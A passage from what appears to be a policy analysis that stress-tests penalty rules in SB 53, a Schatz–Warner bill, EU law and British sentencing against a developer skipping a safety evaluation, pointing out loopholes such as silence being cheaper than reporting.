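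- **Shorten the breach to one day.** The Schatz–Warner row falls from $15 million to $500,000, although skipping the evaluation may be just as dangerous. A minimum sum for each deliberate breach would prevent this.
- **Compare reporting with silence.** Suppose that reporting the incident would reveal the skipped evaluation. Under SB 53, an honest developer could owe $1 million for certain, while a silent one would face a one in four chance of owing $2 million, or $500,000 on average. Silence is cheaper, so the penalty for hiding an incident is too low.
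- **Replace the developer's turnover with its parent's.** The EU row can change by a factor of several hundred, which makes it worth defining whose turnover counts.
- **Apply every discount.** In the British row that includes the gain, a guilty plea can bring the total below what the developer earned from the breach. The clause should take discounts off the fine before adding the gain.
- **Make the breach much worse.** If the developer had released the model with no safeguards at all, the SB 53 row might not change. The British starting point would at most double, from £2 million to £4 million, even if the breach had put a thousand times as many people at risk.
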